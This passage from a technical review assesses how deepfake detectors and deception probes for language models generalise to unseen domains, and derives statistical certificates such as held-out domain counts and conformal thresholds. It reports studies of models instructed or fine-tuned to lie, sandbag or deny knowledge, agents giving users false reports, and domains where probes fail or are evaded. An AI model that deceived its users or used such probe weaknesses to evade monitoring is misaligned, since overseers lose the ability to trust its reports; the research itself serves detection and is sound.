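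More importantly, the detector had already seen most of the benchmark domains in training. Its public deepfake training data come from eight collections, and seven of these also supply test sets. After the addition, the original samples made up only 14 percent of the deepfake data, so training probably fitted the detector less closely to the collections on which the team tested it. Its score could fall on familiar benchmarks and still rise on unfamiliar ones, which the experiment did not measure separately. The team lists a shift in distribution, redundant samples and an unbalanced mixture as possible causes of the lower score.

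Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in speech and found a partial remedy. When they went from six training datasets to eight, the average equal error rate over ten test sets fell from 6.45 to 4.37 percent, but the rate on one test set rose from 12.6 to 16.2 percent. They then capped the number of samples from each combination of source and generator. With at most 500 fakes per combination, the detector used about 3 percent of the data and averaged an equal error rate of 2.77 percent, compared with 3.29 percent when trained on everything. Two of the ten test sets shared a source with the training data, so these averages slightly understate the error on unseen domains. The comparison still suggests that pooled training benefits most from a dataset's domains when none of them dominates.

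The GuangJian Team's experiments also suggest that little transfers between types of forgery. A version trained only on face forgeries correctly classified 88.7 percent of the face images in a mixed benchmark, but only 45.8 percent of those in the generated-image category.

### Material from the internet

Most of the results so far come from fakes that researchers made themselves. Material from the internet is closer to what a deployed detector receives. It has often been produced by unknown generators, edited and compressed.

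WildDeepFake, one of the seven test sets of Wang and colleagues, consists of such material. Their detector trained on all sources and methods had an AUROC of 0.815 there, up from 0.64 with five real sources, so variety helped here too. Its equal error rate was still 26.8 percent, so a threshold that misses about a quarter of the fakes also flags about a quarter of the real faces. Training on more images from the same sources and methods did not help, as detectors trained on a tenth of the images did slightly better on WildDeepFake than those trained on the full set.

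For generated images in general, *Venus-DeFakerOne* reports results on two collections from the internet, SynthWildx and BFree-Online. Its detector was 80.1 percent accurate on the first and 65.7 percent on the second, compared with 99.7 percent on GenImage, which also supplied training data. The highest accuracies among the twelve detectors in the comparison were 83.2 percent on SynthWildx and 78.6 percent on BFree-Online, each from a different detector.

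The team also tested the detector on 71 images from GPT-Image-2, a generator that OpenAI released in 2026. The detector was right on 68 of them, or 95.8 percent. With so few images, the true rate could be as low as 81 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the Hoeffding bound. The set seems to contain only generated images, in which case the 95.8 percent is a detection rate and the test does not measure the false-positive rate.

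The same limitation applies to a speech test by Huang and colleagues, who generated 5,000 clips with each of nine commercial speech services. Their largest detector caught 96.0 percent of the clips on average, ranging from 86.3 percent for ElevenLabs to nearly 100 percent for Google. An earlier detector with about twice as many parameters caught only 39.9 percent of the clips from Qwen3, a speech system from Alibaba, even though it had an equal error rate of 1.2 percent on ITW, a collection of real and fake recordings from the internet.

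Two internet collections can also differ greatly. Huang and colleagues' largest detector had an equal error rate of 0.8 percent on ITW and 6.5 percent on FSW, another collection of online recordings. A good result on one collection gathered "in the wild" is therefore weak evidence about performance on another.

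## Evidence from deception probes in language models

Adding training domains is harder for deception probes than for deepfake detectors, and the labels are less certain. Developers train these probes on a handful of situations at most, and researchers disagree about which of a model's false statements are lies.

### How a deception probe is trained

Several of the studies below build on a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

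1. Take a list of simple factual statements, for instance about the blue whale.
2. Present each statement twice as the model's own reply, once after a system prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at one layer for all tokens of the reply except the last five. This way, the probe mostly sees the reply before it becomes clear whether the statement is true.
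4. Train a logistic regression to tell which of the two prompts the model received.

The training label is therefore the instruction, and the model has not told a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in very different settings, such as those where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations (sandbagging). According to Natarajan and colleagues, the AUROCs were above 0.96.

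The original paper also reported a detection rate of at least 96 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2 percent. AUROC cannot reveal such an error because it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

A domain here is a combination of a kind of lie, a prompt format and a model. A probe reads the activations of one model, so developers usually train a new probe for each model, and the same training method may work on one and fail on another. With the original pair of prompts, Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.518 for sandbagging on Gemma 2 9B.

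### Which kinds of lie transfer

Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection for testing lie detectors, in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open-weight models. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. Probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest responses not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

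Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four of the datasets, using two models. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1, with activations taken 20 and 66 percent of the way through the network. The probes in the last column were trained on half of the test set itself. They read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive, so the comparison is only approximate.

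| Test set | The lie | Probe trained elsewhere | Probe trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | A fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harmful choice | The model picks a wrong answer because the context is harmful | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
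| Denied knowledge | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The probe does best on lies that a prompt asks the model to tell. On denied knowledge, it usually scores honest responses higher than lies, with an AUROC of 0.13. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.87, but developers would need labels from this domain to know to reverse them.

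Training on more examples of one kind of lie doesn't make a detector reliable on other kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies that language models had been instructed to tell. With the most data and full access to activations, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie but 0.67 on other kinds. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC by about 0.06 on the familiar kind but lowered it by 0.015 to 0.028 on average on other kinds. The decline began only after about 560 transcripts, and for two combinations of model and lie, more data helped. The transcripts came from only about 315 statements, so there were fewer than 3,000 independent examples.

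Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained separate probes on three kinds of deception: instructed lies, deception in role-play and statements that contradict a model's beliefs. In all four sizes of Gemma 3, each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind it was trained on. Of the 24 tests on a different kind, 11 gave an AUROC below 0.5, and none reached 0.9. The exact level of transfer is uncertain because the individual results for the largest model average 0.418, while the paper's summary gives a mean of 0.602 for what should be the same tests.

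Training on several kinds of lie can help a probe generalise. On Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues used five Liars' Bench datasets and one set of instruction pairs. Probes trained on one of the six had a mean AUROC of 0.732 on the others. When they trained on five and tested on the sixth, the mean rose to 0.850, or 0.915 if the result on the denied-knowledge set is left out. These averages imply that the probe tested on denied knowledge was only slightly better than chance.

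Moustafa and colleagues found no such benefit from variety. They added fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the training data, separately or together, and the full mixture was not the best choice on any test set. Which type worked best depended on the test set and the layer. But all three types came from one collection, so they may have shared a format. The researchers also added 1,000 examples in total, so the mixture probably had fewer examples of each type. They did no significance tests.

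### Cues that stand in for lying

A probe can score well on denied knowledge by detecting the wording of replies. In this set, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowing something, as do 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues trained an instruction-pair probe on activations from halfway through the network, and it reached 0.936 on the whole set. When they kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", its AUROC fell to 0.779. About one in forty random directions in activation space scored 0.733 or more on the same replies.

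von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three test domains, each of which reverses a cue that often accompanies the truth:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model comes to consider a false answer more likely than a true one.
- Agreement with a persona: the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, so the true answer contradicts the persona.
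- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, follows the instruction.

Each of the eight earlier probes tested failed in at least one of the domains. A new linear probe passed all three tests. Its training data combined elementary facts with answers that conflict with an instruction, so its training had already covered compliance as a cue. The result still supports building domains that break a known cue instead of relying on randomly chosen domains to do so.

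Kumar tested a similar remedy for changes in style. Kumar trained one probe on plain answers to factual questions, given under honest or deceptive system prompts, and another on those answers plus answers in the style of a pirate, an academic, a robot and a poet. Both were tested on four other styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples each. The table gives the probes' AUROCs on Gemma 3 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters.

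| Held-out style | 4B, plain training | 4B, varied training | 27B, plain training | 27B, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The varied training data helped, and nearly all the gain came from the Shakespearean and sarcastic answers. Kumar reports a larger gain by comparing with an earlier test, in which the plain probe for the 27B model had a mean AUROC of 0.485 over all eight styles. But that probe read layer 27, and the figures in the table come from layer 34, where the plain probe already averages 0.918 over the same styles. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the change of layer.

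The new styles also contain the same kind of lie and instruction. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labelled deceptive in the plain dataset, the model had been told to lie but may have answered correctly anyway. The probe scored these examples as highly as the successful lies, so it seems to detect the instruction to deceive. Kumar concedes that varied training may only have produced a more robust detector of such instructions.

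### One probe or several

Dwork and colleagues' theorem on the number of training domains assumes that some classifier does acceptably well on every domain, but Natarajan and colleagues doubt that a single probe can detect all deception. They varied the pair of system prompts in the original recipe and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets for Gemma 2 9B. Sixteen of the pairs each described one type of deception, such as evasion, bluffing or forgery.

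| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original pair of prompts | 0.689 |
| Single best probe, chosen on 150 examples kept out of the test | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

The small gain from the best single probe doesn't refute the assumption, because the comparison covers only the few dozen probes that these prompts produced, and the class contains every setting of the weights. A better test would be to train one probe on labelled examples from all ten datasets and then measure its error on new examples from each. Probes trained on one dataset at a time reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, but it is not known whether a single probe could do this well on all nine.

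Even if a universally good probe exists, training may not find it. In Al Zami and colleagues' experiments, training on five kinds of data did not produce a probe that recognised denied knowledge. A developer cannot tell from this result whether no such probe exists or whether five kinds of data were too few to find it.

The gain from choosing a probe for each dataset is overstated for the same reason that the best score among a thousand random probes is. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, which is about what 150 lies and 150 honest responses would give. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 16 scores will average about 0.75. A researcher who chose that probe would report a gain of about 0.05, although all the probes are equally good.

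Some of the differences between probes are real, however. Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. This supports their claim that different probes work best for different kinds of deception, but choosing the probe still requires labelled examples from the new domain. A developer with such examples could instead train a probe on them, which worked far better in these experiments.

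They also tested whether knowing the type of deception in advance is enough. They generated a dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 datasets but was among the three best probes on only 8. The model's instructions in these datasets described the same behaviour as the matching training prompt, in different words. A company that monitors a model for unplanned deception wouldn't have such a close match.

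### Disputed labels

Suppose a model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues label this a lie because it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant. They argue that the user sees the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Cooney and colleagues point out that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case the statement is not a lie by their definition.

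The choice of how to define deception limits what any detector can achieve. If the same role-played falsehoods make up a fifth of the responses in each of two test sets, but are labelled deceptive in one and not deceptive in the other, any classifier's error rates on the two sets add up to at least 0.2. The joint error λ is therefore at least 0.2, however good the training data is.

Labels can also be doubtful when researchers fine-tune a model to lie. The model may have come to believe what it says, or it may have learned to give the answer automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They also found wrong labels in the harm-pressure part of Liars' Bench, which may partly explain the poor results there.

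They therefore trained 13 models that state a belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their final answer. For example, one model reasons that the user is female, uses feminine forms in a French translation, and then denies knowing the user's gender. Two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on token probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 models. So doubtful labels can't explain all the failures of transfer. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the 13 models, but the researchers had selected models whose lies were visible in that reasoning.

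### From AUROC to a detection rate

One probe from Al Zami and colleagues is a counterexample to premise 5, the step from an average score to acceptable error rates. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on denied knowledge, ranking most of the lies above the honest answers in the same set. But all 139 lies scored below a threshold set on other material, where it flagged 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions.

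Setting a separate threshold for each domain has limited benefit. Al Zami and colleagues also set the threshold to flag 1 percent of each dataset's honest answers, which requires labels from that dataset. With these thresholds, the same probe caught 32 percent of lies on Llama, and none of the six detectors they compared this way caught more than 47 percent on any model.

In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues tested probes on records of AI agents that had carried out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. The probe with an AUROC of 0.979 looked for false claims in the agents' reports to the user. Its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold:

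| False positives per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught, of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7 (18.9 percent) |
| 2 percent | 21 (56.8 percent) |
| 5 percent | 37 (100 percent) |

With only 37 deceptive runs, the Hoeffding margin at 95 percent confidence is plus or minus 22 percentage points, so the true detection rate at the 2 percent threshold could be anywhere from 35 to 79 percent. The false-positive rates also look better than they are, because they are measured per turn, while the detection rates are measured per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 2 percent false-positive rate per turn would flag about 28 percent of honest runs of that length, and a 1 percent rate would flag about 15 percent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower these shares.

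The agents in this test used Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the records. The probe's high AUROC is therefore evidence that the written record contains signs of false reporting. The test did not measure whether the activations of the agent's own model would reveal a lie.

### Few training domains

These studies use very few distinct training domains, even on a generous count. The table leaves out AgentDecept because its test runs came from the same benchmark as its real training examples.

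| Work | Training domains per probe | AUROC on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues, best single probe | 1 pair of instructions | 0.721 (mean of ten datasets) |
| Goyal and colleagues | 1 kind of lie | 0.67 (mean) |
| Kumar, transfer between kinds | 1 kind of deception | 0.147–0.874 |
| Kumar, varied styles | 1 kind of lie in 5 styles | 0.979 and 0.983 (means, new styles only) |
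| Moustafa and colleagues | Up to 4 sources or types of lie | 0.13–0.84 (Mistral, basic linear probe) |
| Al Zami and colleagues, combined training | 5 datasets | 0.850 (mean) |

For a class of a million classifiers, the earlier formula required 328 random training domains to limit failures to 5 percent of new domains. With five training domains, it guarantees only that the chosen classifier fails on at most 97 percent. Even that guarantee assumes that the classifier passed on all five domains and that they were drawn at random, but researchers chose these datasets deliberately. The general bounds require far more domains for a probe with thousands of weights. It takes 29 domains to expose even a single spurious cue that fails in a tenth of domains.

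The probes sometimes transfer well after training on a single pair of instructions, which is better than these figures might suggest. But one would also expect a probe to work on insider trading and fail on denied knowledge if it had been trained on too few domains to separate lying from the cues that accompany it. The AUROCs of 0.13 also show that domains with reversed cues, which the lower bounds use, occur among lies.

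Al Zami and colleagues tried to replace labelled lies with role-play. They averaged a model's activations over 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. On Llama, its mean AUROC across the six sets was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one set. On Qwen 2.5, the figures were 0.453 and 0.559. Asking the roles more varied questions didn't help. On Llama, a bank of 60 similar questions gave a mean AUROC of 0.904 on the five Liars' Bench datasets, while replacing half the questions with more diverse ones typically gave 0.890.

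More domains are hard to obtain because each requires a new way to make a model lie and a way to establish what the model believes. Kumar planned a sandbagging dataset but dropped it because the models rarely complied with instructions to underperform. A developer who trained on all seven Liars' Bench datasets would have seven training domains and none of the benchmark left for testing.

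## What testing on held-out domains can certify

Developers who hold out some domains for testing need far fewer domains than the training bounds require, because the size of the hypothesis class doesn't matter once the detector is fixed. The same test works for a probe with 4,097 adjustable values and a network with 86 million.

### Counting the domains that pass

Suppose the developers have fixed the detector and its threshold, and have decided what counts as passing in a domain, for instance a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 percent. They then draw n new domains at random from the domain distribution. For now, assume that they learn the detector's true error rates in each domain.

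If the detector fails on a share γ of all domains, it passes on all n with probability (1 − γ)ⁿ. This is below δ whenever γ is above 1 − δ^(1/n). So if the detector passes on all n domains, the developers can claim with confidence 1 − δ that

γ ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

| Held-out domains, all passed | Largest share of failing domains at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 7 | 35 percent |
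| 10 | 26 percent |
| 29 | 9.8 percent |
| 59 | 5.0 percent |
| 299 | 1.0 percent |

Testing for the 5 percent limit takes 59 held-out domains, compared with the 328 training domains calculated earlier for a class of a million classifiers. Most benchmarks have fewer than 59 domains. Even if a deepfake detector had passed on all seven test sets used in the scaling study, it could still fail on up to 35 percent of domains.

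The 95 percent confidence level refers to the draw of test domains. A detector that fails on more than 5 percent of domains will pass on all 59 in at most one draw in 20. The 5 percent limit applies to the share of domains, not the share of items or customers. A customer whose material all comes from one failing domain may get only errors, and the certificate does not limit how severe those errors are.

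Developers can allow some failures if they decide how many before testing. Certifying the 5 percent limit then requires testing 93 domains if one failure is allowed, or 124 if two are.

### Adding the errors within each domain

In practice, developers have only a sample from each domain. If the false-positive rate in a domain is r, a sample of m independent negatives produces no false alarm with probability (1 − r)ᵐ. For r = 0.1 percent, this probability falls below 5 percent at m = 2,995, so a sample of that size with no false alarms shows with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The Hoeffding bound requires about 1.5 million negatives for the same conclusion, because it doesn't take into account that the measured rate is zero.

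The two levels combine as follows:

1. Call a domain bad if the detector's false-positive rate there is above 0.1 percent. A bad domain produces a clean sample of 2,995 negatives with probability at most 0.05.
2. If a share γ of domains are bad, a randomly drawn domain produces a clean sample with probability at most (1 − γ) + 0.05γ, or 1 − 0.95γ.
3. For γ = 0.05, this is 0.9525. The probability that n independent domains all produce clean samples is at most 0.9525ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at n = 62.

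If a detector produces no false positives on 2,995 negatives from each of 62 domains, about 186,000 negatives in all, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its false-positive rate exceeds 0.1 percent in at most 5 percent of domains. If each domain's false-positive rate were known exactly, 59 domains would be enough, so the uncertainty within domains adds three.

Developers can also use the same 62 domains to certify a detection rate. If the detector catches less than 90 percent of positives in a domain, the probability of 29 detections in a row is below 0.05. The developers can therefore call a domain bad if either its false-positive rate or its detection rate is unacceptable, and pass it only if it yields 29 detected positives as well as 2,995 clean negatives. A bad domain still passes with probability at most 0.05, because it would have to pass the test for the rate that is unacceptable.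 This replaces premise 5 with a direct measurement at the operating point.

More domains can make up for smaller samples. With 1,000 negatives per domain, the developers need 94 domains but only 94,000 negatives. The total is about half as large because a new domain provides information about both levels, and another negative from the same domain about only one.

But these tests are too strict for most good detectors. Suppose a detector's false-positive rate is 0.01 percent in every domain, a tenth of the maximum allowed. Among 186,000 negatives, it produces about 19 false alarms on average, and the chance that it produces none is about one in 100 million. It would need a rate of about 1 in 270,000 to pass even half the time.

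A usable test must therefore tolerate some errors, which takes more data. If the developers accept up to five false alarms per domain, they need about 10,500 negatives from each, or about 650,000 in total. With fewer, a bad domain would pass too often. The detector with the 0.01 percent rate now passes on all 62 domains about 95 percent of the time. If the developers also tolerate one failed domain, they need 98 domains and about a million negatives.

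A million negatives may be practical to collect for an image detector, but for a deception probe, 98 independent kinds of situation would be much harder to find than a million honest responses.

### When the test domains are not a random sample

The certificate needs no assumption about the hypothesis class or the joint error, but it still depends on premise 3, that the tested and future domains come from the same distribution over domains. There are several reasons to doubt this premise.

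Researchers usually choose benchmarks rather than sampling them at random, and they choose what is available, what they can label, and what works in the laboratory. Kumar's sandbagging dataset, which was dropped because the models rarely complied, would have added a kind of test domain that benchmarks now underrepresent. The chosen domains may be easier or harder than typical ones, and counting how many a detector passes does not show which.

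Developers can partly solve this by listing domains and drawing from the list at random. For example, Park and Owens downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face. A developer could draw 62 generators from such a list and test the detection rate on each one's images. False alarms depend on the real images, so certifying the false-positive rate would require a second list, of real-image sources. The certificates would hold only for the lists. If a share q of the domains in use is not on the list, the limit on the failing share rises from γ to (1 − q)γ + q. With γ at 5 percent and q at 20 percent, that is 24 percent.

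Shared ancestry matters in the same way. Even if half the generators on the list derive from one base model, random draws from the list are still independent, so the certificate for the list is valid. But if the developers want to make a claim about generators built on base models that don't exist yet, each base model counts as one domain. If the 62 generators derive from seven base models and the detector always passes or fails on a whole family, the developers have only seven passes, which leaves the limit at 35 percent even if base models arise at random.

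Generators also change over time, so a certificate becomes outdated. The formula with q applies here too, if q is the share of domains in use that have appeared since the test. The developers can estimate q from market data or from the items they receive, and repeat the test when q gets too large. They can't use the old test to predict how the detector will do on the new domains.

Adversaries are a more serious problem because they choose their domain after seeing how the detector behaves. A detector that fails on 1 percent of domains has a 55 percent chance of passing on all 59 randomly chosen ones. An attacker who finds that 1 percent can then use only those domains, and the detector will miss every attack even though the certificate was correct. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) draws a related distinction between ordinary covariate shift, where the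 test distribution is fixed in advance, and "feedback covariate shift", where it depends on which training data were drawn, as when someone uses a model's predictions to decide what to collect next. Guarantees exist for feedback covariate shift too, but they rely on weights that reflect this dependence, which an attacker is unlikely to disclose.

Developers also weaken the guarantee if they use the test domains to choose a model. Suppose they test 20 detectors on the same 59 domains and release one that passes on all of them. By the union bound, the upper limit on the share of domains where it fails is 9.7 percent instead of 5, and getting back to 5 percent takes 117 domains. This correction assumes that the developers had all 20 detectors before the test. If they retrain a detector based on which domains it failed on, those domains become training domains. BlenD's final version was chosen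 on a validation set related to four of its test sets, which is a mild case of this problem.

### Certificates for shifts of limited size

Some certificates replace the random draw with a limit on how far the new domain may be from the old one. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure this with the Hellinger distance H between the two distributions over labelled examples. Its square is

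H² = 1 − Σ √(p(z) · q(z)),

where p(z) and q(z) are the probabilities of the labelled example z in the old and the new domain. H is 0 if the domains are identical and 1 if they share no examples. Like the held-out test, the certificate treats the detector as a black box.

The limit has a short proof for error rates. Let Rₛ be the error in the old domain, Rₜ the error in the new one, and ρ the largest distance the developers allow for.

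1. Split the sum into the examples the detector gets wrong and those it gets right. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first part is at most √(RₛRₜ) and the second at most √((1 − Rₛ)(1 − Rₜ)).
2. Write Rₛ as sin²a and Rₜ as sin²b, with both angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The two limits then add up to cos(b − a).
3. Since H is at most ρ, the whole sum is at least 1 − ρ². So cos(b − a) ≥ 1 − ρ², and b is at most a + c, where c is the angle whose cosine is 1 − ρ².

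The error in the new domain is therefore at most sin²(a + c), as long as a + c is no more than 90 degrees. Written out, this is the formula of Weber and colleagues:

Rₜ ≤ Rₛ + 2(1 − ρ²) · √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(Rₛ(1 − Rₛ)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²) · (1 − 2Rₛ).

For a detector with an error of 2 percent, the limit is 7.8 percent at ρ = 0.1, 17 percent at ρ = 0.2 and 29 percent at ρ = 0.3. A version for AUROC allows a distance of ρ for each class, positives and negatives. At ρ = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.98 could fall to 0.89.

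Weber and colleagues computed certificates with 99 percent confidence for large networks, including a classifier for the 1,000 image categories of ImageNet. For ImageNet, they report the first non-vacuous certificates for new domains. They also generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on an image dataset and a review dataset. The measured errors stayed within the certified range, but there was a clear gap between the errors and the certified limit.

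Some of this gap arises because the certificate covers every shift of a given size. Suppose the share of lies falls from 50 to 1 percent and nothing else changes. The Hellinger distance is 0.475, so for a detector with an error of 2 percent before the shift, the certified upper limit on the error afterwards is 54 percent. But an error of 2 percent on balanced data allows a false-positive rate of at most 4 percent, so the error after this change cannot exceed 4 percent.

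The main difficulty is finding ρ. The distance already includes changes in the labels, so the formula has no λ, but developers can't measure the distance from unlabelled data. Under covariate shift, the distance depends only on the inputs, but Weber and colleagues describe estimating it from data as "largely an open problem".

The distance also grows quickly with the number of inputs that shift. If one normally distributed activation shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, H is 0.035. If 100 independent activations shift by that amount, H is 0.34 and the limit for the same detector is 35 percent. If all 4,096 shift, H is 0.997 and the formula gives no limit. The certificate is more useful for a known, modest change in the mix of material than for a new generator.

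### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, sets thresholds to give a chosen average error rate. It requires no assumption about the detector or the shape of the distribution. Suppose a developer wants to flag at most 1 percent of honest responses and has 999 honest responses that were not used in training. The developer sets the threshold at the 990th lowest of their scores and flags any response that scores above it. If a new honest response comes from the same domain, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1 percent.

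This probability is an average over possible calibration samples. In about one sample in 20, the threshold gives an actual false-positive rate above roughly 1.6 percent. A conformal threshold therefore gives a weaker guarantee than the test with 2,995 negatives, which bounds the false-positive rate of one particular detector at a stated confidence level.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to a new domain with different inputs but the same labelling rule. They use the same importance weights w(x) as before. For a new item x, calibration item i gets the share

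w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The new item's own share, w(x) divided by the same sum, is placed at a score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α, where α is the tolerated error rate.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, using five input variables to predict intervals that should contain the true noise level 90 percent of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal intervals contained it 90.2 percent of the time without a shift and 82.2 percent after a simulated shift in two inputs. Under the shift, coverage was 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with weights estimated by a classifier that distinguished old from new inputs. The weighted results varied more from split to split than the results without a shift, as expected from a smaller effective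 sample size.

The guarantee can hold simply because the detector flags nothing. If the 999 calibration responses have an average weight of 1, a new response with a weight above about 10 carries more than 1 percent of the total weight. Its threshold is then infinite, so the detector can't flag it, whatever its score. Responses that are typical of the new domain and rare in the old one are the most likely to have such weights. With thousands of activations, nearly every response from a new domain could have one. Estimating the weights adds further error, and the five-variable experiment is an easy case for estimation.

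*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the labelling rule stays the same. It calibrates on weighted examples from the source together with target examples, which each have a weight of 1. A developer therefore needs some data from the new domain to use the method, which rules out domains that don't exist yet.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) addresses domains that nobody has sampled, using the same two-level sampling as the bounds on the number of training domains. Pooled examples from the same few domains are not exchangeable with an example from a new domain. But if the developers pick one example at random from each of k domains, these k examples and one from a new domain are independent draws from the same mixture, so ordinary conformal prediction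 applies with a sample size of k.

The number of domains, k, is again the limiting factor. The method gives useful answers only if k is greater than 1/α − 1, so an error rate of 10 percent requires at least 10 domains, 1 percent at least 100, and 0.1 percent at least 1,000. Extra examples from each domain don't lower these numbers.

Using a single example per domain also makes the result depend heavily on which examples were picked. In a simulation with 100 groups, Dunn and colleagues recomputed a 90 percent interval 1,000 times from the same data, and its upper end ranged from 1.6 to 3.6. Combining many subsamples narrowed that range to 2.4–2.7. The combined version has a proven coverage guarantee of only 80 percent, although its coverage was about 90 percent in simulations. A third version averages the score distributions of all groups and gives the smallest intervals, but its guarantee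 holds only as the number of groups goes to infinity. In one set of simulations, its coverage fell below 90 percent with about 35 groups or fewer.

The guarantee is also an average over domains, so an error rate of 10 percent still allows complete failure on a tenth of them. For repeated measurements of the same case, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, offer a stronger guarantee that limits how unevenly the errors can be distributed. The prediction sets become larger if the underlying model is poorly calibrated.

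### Answers that contain more than one label

A developer who wants a low false-positive rate in most new domains, rather than a low average across them, can find the threshold that flags 1 percent of honest responses in each of n fresh domains and set the detector to the highest one. Its false-positive rate in a new domain then exceeds 1 percent only if that domain would have needed a higher threshold. If the domains are random draws, the probability of this is at most 1/(n + 1), or 5 percent with 19 domains, apart from sampling error within each domain.

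Using the highest threshold lowers the detection rate, since lies that score below it go unflagged. Tsibulsky and colleagues make this tradeoff visible by letting the predictor answer with several labels. Their "robust conformal" method includes a label in the answer if its score passes the threshold from any training domain. Another of their methods, SET-COVER, trains networks directly to keep the answers short while including each correct label often enough in every training domain.

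They tested both methods on real data from WILDS. In each new domain, the answers were supposed to include each label for at least 90 percent of the items to which it applies. The table gives the share of unseen domains that reached this target, with the typical number of labels per answer in brackets. The pooled method sets thresholds for an average of 90 percent across separate calibration domains. The tumour task has two possible labels and the other two tasks have three.

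| Task | Ordinary single answer | Pooled thresholds | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images, by patient | 63% (1.00) | 33% (1.24) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| Land use in satellite images, by place and year | 8% (1.00) | 23% (1.10) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Animals in camera images, by location | 71% (1.00) | 73% (1.14) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

On the tumour images, robust conformal reached the target for nearly all new patients. But if it never gave an empty answer, it typically gave both labels for about four in five images. A lie detector that answered "lie or honest" this often would leave most decisions to human reviewers. SET-COVER rarely gave more than one label, but it missed the target in 18 to 29 percent of new domains.

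The 1/(n + 1) guarantee doesn't apply to these experiments because the thresholds came from the same domains as the training data. Scores are usually better on training data than on new data, which may be why robust conformal reached the target in only 43 percent of the new domains on satellite images. A developer could still certify the finished predictor in the ordinary way by testing it on 59 further domains, with an extra limit on how often it may give both labels.

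### Learning methods that may decline

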